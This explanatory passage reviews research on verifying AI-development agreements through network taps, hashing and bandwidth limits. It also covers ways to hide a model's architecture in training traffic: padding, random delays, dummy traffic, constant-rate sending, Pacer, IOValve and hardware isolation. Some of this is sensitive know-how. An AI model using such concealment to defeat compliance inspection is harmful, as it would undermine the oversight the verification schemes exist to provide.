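An inspector might be allowed to observe the traffic to check that a country or company is following an agreement on AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes this as one of six ways to check compliance. Devices on the network would record random samples of the data passing between AI chips, including the programs the chips run. Computers trusted by both sides would then compare the recordings with the work the developer had declared.

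Unlike an attacker, an inspector has the developer's description of the work. An inspector who knew the declared architecture and software settings could calculate the expected gradient sizes and compare them with the traffic, without working out the layers from scratch. Matching sizes wouldn't prove that the declaration was true, since different models can have the same gradient sizes, so the proposal also includes reading the data and rerunning some of the calculations. The trusted computers would have to do this without revealing the developer's secrets to the inspector.

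Baker and colleagues compare two places for the taps. Taps on individual chips would capture the most traffic, but they would have to handle terabytes per second on proprietary connections, and manufacturers would probably have to redesign hardware. Taps between servers would be easier to build and would have to handle only about 100 GB per second, but they would miss traffic that stays inside a server. In either case, storing all the data would fill a one-terabyte drive in at most about ten seconds, so the proposal relies on samples or immediate processing.

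These inspectors need to read the contents of the traffic, so encryption hinders them more than it hinders an observer who measures only sizes. The developer would have to share keys with computers that it supervises, or leave the traffic between chips unencrypted. Even with readable data, the researchers call checking that a cluster ran only the declared program "an unsolved problem".

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design for taps at the boundary of a data centre. A device would calculate hashes (short fingerprints) of the data entering and leaving, and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the developer would keep the original data. The inspector could later pick some hashes and ask for the matching data, which a separate secure facility would check. If 0.1% of the records were false,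 checking 3,200 at random would find at least one false record with 96% probability.

These taps wouldn't see the gradients that servers exchange inside the data centre, and the researchers leave taps on the internal network to later work. They also say their design still needs empirical validation. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They argue that specialised hardware could close the gap, since similar devices already process traffic at that speed.

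Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting the traffic instead of analysing it. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal connections but a connection to the outside that is only fast enough for the text a model reads and writes, not for gradients. In one estimate, Cankaya and colleagues use 2,000 tokens per second per GPU, which at four bytes per token is about 1 MB per second for 128 GPUs. At that speed, sending the 16 GB gradient of Llama 3 8B would take more than four hours for each training step. Scher and Thiergart think that this method would need physical inspections but only minor changes to existing technology, and that most of the other methods they review need years of research.

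*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter outside the chips can detect training hidden in a workload the developer has declared as inference. Over a long training run, its statistical test catches most such cases within a day. No one appears to have published a comparable test of network taps on a training cluster.

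## What would hide the architecture, and at what cost?

Sending encrypted data at a constant rate, whatever the job is doing, should hide the layers, because the traffic would look the same for every model. It also uses the most network capacity. Defences that use less capacity disrupt only part of the inference.

No published work appears to test a defence against recovering layer sizes. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026), a survey, lists uniform padding, random timing and isolated sections of a 5G network as defences for federated learning. Shuvo and colleagues discuss padding and random schedules for Wi-Fi and warn that both take up bandwidth and time, but they don't test either. *FLINT* tests padding on training traffic, but its attacker tries to identify only the model's family.

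### Equal-sized buckets

Merging gradients into buckets of exactly equal size would stop an observer from splitting a training step's traffic into layers. PyTorch's default buckets vary in size because PyTorch never splits a tensor, so one of VGG-16's buckets is 411 MB. To make them equal, the software would have to treat the whole gradient as one long array and cut it every 25 MB, even in the middle of a tensor.

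This adds almost no data, but the timing can still reveal large layers. VGG-16's biggest weight tensor becomes ready all at once, so about 16 buckets could leave one after another without a pause. An observer who counted them would know some layer has roughly 400 MB of weights. The software could prevent this by sending nothing until the backward pass ends, but training would lose the speedup from overlapping communication with computation, which was 38% for ResNet50.

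### Padding

Padding adds meaningless bytes to a transfer, so the observer can no longer convert its size into a number of parameters. The cost depends on how unequal the transfers are. In PyTorch, VGG-16's six buckets are about 16, 67, 411, 28, 28 and 2 MB, or 553 MB in total. The table compares three ways to pad them:

| Method | Data per step | Extra data | What an observer can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
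| No padding | 553 MB | None | All six sizes |
| Pad every bucket to the largest | 2,466 MB | 346% | Number of buckets and size of the largest |
| Cut each bucket into 25 MB pieces and pad its last piece | 650 MB | 17% | Each bucket's size to within 25 MB, if pauses separate the buckets |
| Join all the buckets, cut into 25 MB pieces and pad only the last | 575 MB | 4% | Total size to within 25 MB |

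Joining the buckets before padding them adds by far the least traffic, and it hides the individual sizes better than padding each bucket separately. But the observer can count 23 pieces of 25 MB, so the gradient must be between 550 and 575 MB. At four bytes per value, the model has between 137.5 and 143.75 million parameters, which rules out most other published models. Recording more steps wouldn't narrow this range, because the padding is the same each time.

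Hiding the total gradient size adds more overhead. If a developer padded every model's gradient to 1 GB, VGG-16 would send 81% more data, and AlexNet, with a gradient of 246 MB, would send about four times as much. The proportional increase is largest for small models because every gradient is padded to the same size.

Padding also leaves the timing of training steps visible. In the 5G experiment, padding the updates increased traffic by 14% to 89%, but the attacker still identified the family in 79.8% of the recordings. The researchers conclude that a defence would also have to hide the timing of the rounds.

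### Random order and random delays

Sending tensors in a random order makes it harder for the observer to list the layers from last to first. All workers would have to use the same random order and hold back gradients that were ready, which would again reduce the overlap between communication and computation.

Even if the software shuffles the weight tensors, the observer can often work out their original order. The small three-layer model has tensors of 1,000 × 500, 500 × 500 and 500 × 10. These form a chain in only one way, because each layer must have as many outputs as the next layer has inputs.

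Random delays blur the pauses between layers, but an observer who can match up the same pause in each step can remove much of the randomness by averaging over many steps. If the delays vary by about 10 milliseconds, the average over 10,000 steps is accurate to about 0.1 milliseconds. Random delays would also do little to stop the attack by Dai and colleagues from separating tensors, because it looks for small packets rather than pauses.

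Delay is expensive in synchronous training because every worker waits for the slowest. Suppose each of N workers waits for a random time between zero and D before sending its gradient. The average wait for one worker is D/2, but the average time until the last worker is ready is

D × N / (N + 1).

If each worker adds its own random delay of up to 100 milliseconds, training loses an average of 89 milliseconds per step with eight workers and 99.9 with 1,024, because each step waits for the slowest worker. Using the same random delay for all workers would reduce the average loss to 50 milliseconds, but the observer could then compare workers to see what the delays had in common.

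In the 5G experiment, jamming a single client's radio connection lengthened the average round from 44 to 243 seconds for a CNN and from 26 to 195 seconds for an RNN. The jamming was not a defence, but it shows how much one slow client can delay training. When the server instead updated the model without waiting for every client, training continued, but late and incomplete updates temporarily made the model less accurate.

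### Dummy traffic

Workers can also send fake messages, which the receivers discard. If the software changes their sizes at every step, an observer can filter them out by keeping only the sizes that recur. Fake tensors that keep the same sizes throughout training are harder to remove, because they look like extra layers. They would have to go through the same allreduce as the real ones, so a set of fake tensors as large as the model would double the traffic. Even then, an observer who suspected VGG-16 could check whether all of its tensor sizes appeared in the traffic.

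Research on web browsing shows why hiding one property of the traffic may not be enough. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) studied visits to 95 websites through Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. Tor sends data in 512-byte units, so packet sizes reveal almost nothing. Packet directions still revealed 0.637 bits of information about which site a person was visiting, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A defence that injects dummy packets reduced this leakage by 63%, but timing continued to reveal a small amount.

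Traffic direction is probably less useful to an attacker in ring allreduce, where each worker sends and receives at the same time. With a parameter server, direction separates the gradients that workers send from the parameters they receive, so a defence would have to disguise both.

### Sending at a constant rate

With constant-rate sending, every machine sends encrypted packets of one size at fixed intervals, using dummy data when it has no real data to send. The observer sees no steps, pauses or transfer sizes, so the inference fails at its first stage. The observer can still see the endpoints, the sending rate and perhaps the length of the whole job.

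The developer has to choose between wasting capacity and slowing training down. Suppose four machines train VGG-16 over 10-gigabit links, and each step takes 1.5 seconds of calculation followed by a ring allreduce. Each machine has to send 830 MB of real data per step:

| Constant rate | Exchange | Whole step | Share of traffic that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 0.66 seconds | 2.16 seconds | 31% |
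| 5 gigabits per second | 1.33 seconds | 2.83 seconds | 47% |

Halving the rate makes training take 31% longer, and more than half the traffic is still dummy data. Overlapping communication with calculation would improve both rows. The dummy data may do little harm on a link that nobody else uses, but on shared switches it takes capacity from other jobs.

The rate also must not depend on the architecture. If a developer chose the lowest rate at which each model trained efficiently, an observer could use the rate to estimate the model's size.

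### Pacer: different schedules for public categories

*Pacer* (Mehta, Alzayat and colleagues, 2022) reduces this waste by letting the traffic pattern depend on public information. The system protects cloud customers from others who share the network. It pads packets to one size and sends them on a schedule, using dummy packets when the customer's program has nothing ready. The part that controls the timing runs outside the customer's virtual machine, so delays inside it don't affect when packets leave.

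The researchers tested Pacer on a video service and a medical website. For the website, they divided the pages into three groups of at least 2,048 pages each and gave all pages in a group the same traffic pattern. An observer could learn which group a page belonged to, but not which page it was. This required 143% more data on average. The server's maximum throughput fell by 14.4%, and responses took 10 to 18 times as long. A faster schedule cut response times to three to five times the original but reduced maximum throughput by about 30%.

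Delay mattered less for video. Fetching a five-second segment took 30 milliseconds instead of less than one, or 400 milliseconds when the videos were on separate servers, but playback never paused. To test the protection, the researchers trained a classifier to identify which of four videos was being streamed, using recordings of the traffic. Its confidence in the correct video was above 99% without Pacer and about 25% with it, which is no better than guessing.

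Mehta and colleagues didn't test Pacer on model training or against architecture inference. Its approach could hide a model's architecture if a cloud gave every model below some published size the same traffic schedule. Training might suit this approach better than web browsing does, because each training step transfers nearly the same amount of data. But the prototype used two processor cores to send 7.67 gigabits per second, a small fraction of the speed of a modern training network.

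*NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2024) uses differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness to limit what an observer can learn. The paper demonstrates this on video streaming and a web service. Training would be difficult to protect this way because the same transfers repeat thousands of times, and the guarantee generally weakens with each repetition.

### IOValve: constant-rate traffic for language models

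*IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) applied constant-rate sending to language-model training to stop malicious training software from leaking confidential data by altering the size or timing of its messages. Because this defence makes the traffic independent of what the software does, it should also hide the architecture.

IOValve runs on a programmable network card with its own processor and memory. The card fetches data from the server, divides it into units of 256 KiB by default, encrypts them, and sends one unit to each partner machine at fixed intervals. If no data is waiting, or if the receiver's memory is full, it sends a dummy unit instead. The server can't write to the network directly, so a program that overloads the server's memory shouldn't be able to disturb the timing.

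The researchers connected two servers, each with one Nvidia P40 graphics processor, by a 100-gigabit cable. With IOValve, fine-tuning (further training) existing Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100 to 500 example instructions took 2.1% to 4.1% longer. Training and fine-tuning models for molecular simulation took 3.4% and 5.1% longer.

These figures may understate the slowdown for large training jobs. The researchers fine-tuned with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model and so leaves fewer gradients to exchange. Computation was also slow enough to hide much of the network delay. In tests of communication alone, IOValve reduced throughput by 19% to 39% for exchanges above 30 MB, and by more for smaller ones. If shaping made each exchange take 50% longer, and communication didn't overlap with computation, a job that spends 10% of its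 time communicating would take 5% longer, and one that spends 40% would take 20% longer.

Two machines joined by a direct cable also don't have to share a network. In a cluster, every pair of machines that might communicate would need a constant stream between them. If the operator created streams only where the job needed them, an observer could still tell from the endpoints that the machines formed a ring or how many shared a copy of the model.

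Lee and colleagues' security experiment measured whether activity on one server delayed messages from another. It didn't test whether an observer could recover an architecture. Overloading the server's memory lengthened the average delay by 44% with an ordinary setup, but by less than 1% when the messages went to the card's own memory. They switched off constant-rate sending for this test to make any interference easier to detect. The result therefore supports one part of the design, but a direct test would have to record traffic from the complete design and run an attack on it.

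### Keeping other customers off the hardware

If the only likely observers are other cloud customers, dedicated hardware may be cheaper than disguising the traffic. It prevents those customers from recording the traffic, though it doesn't make a recording any harder to analyze. A developer who already fills whole servers pays little or nothing extra for exclusive use of them, but one who needs only three graphics processors in an eight-processor server would also pay for the other five.

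Separate virtual machines may not be enough. *NVBleed* found that activity on the links between graphics processors was visible from another virtual machine on Google Cloud. Separate servers don't fully solve the problem either, because an attacker can detect traffic through delays on a shared network link farther away, as Mehta and colleagues point out. The developer would also need exclusive use of those links, or a schedule that gives each customer fixed time slots. Fixed slots waste capacity when traffic comes in bursts, as gradient traffic does, and every switch along the route would have to follow the same schedule.

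*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* compares padding and isolation as defences against the side channel through a server's main memory. Without either, the attacker distinguished workloads with 96% accuracy. Padding the victim's program so that it used an extra 64 MiB of memory reduced accuracy to 70%, even after the attacker retrained the classifier on padded examples, and 256 MiB reduced it to chance. Isolation through separate memory controllers was nearly as effective without padding.

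Dedicated hardware does not protect against the people who run the network. Lee and colleagues trust the cloud company to honour its contracts, but design their defence against its employees and intruders who gain control of its software. A developer worried about the same attackers would need to shape the traffic before it reached the company's switches, even on a cluster with no other customers.
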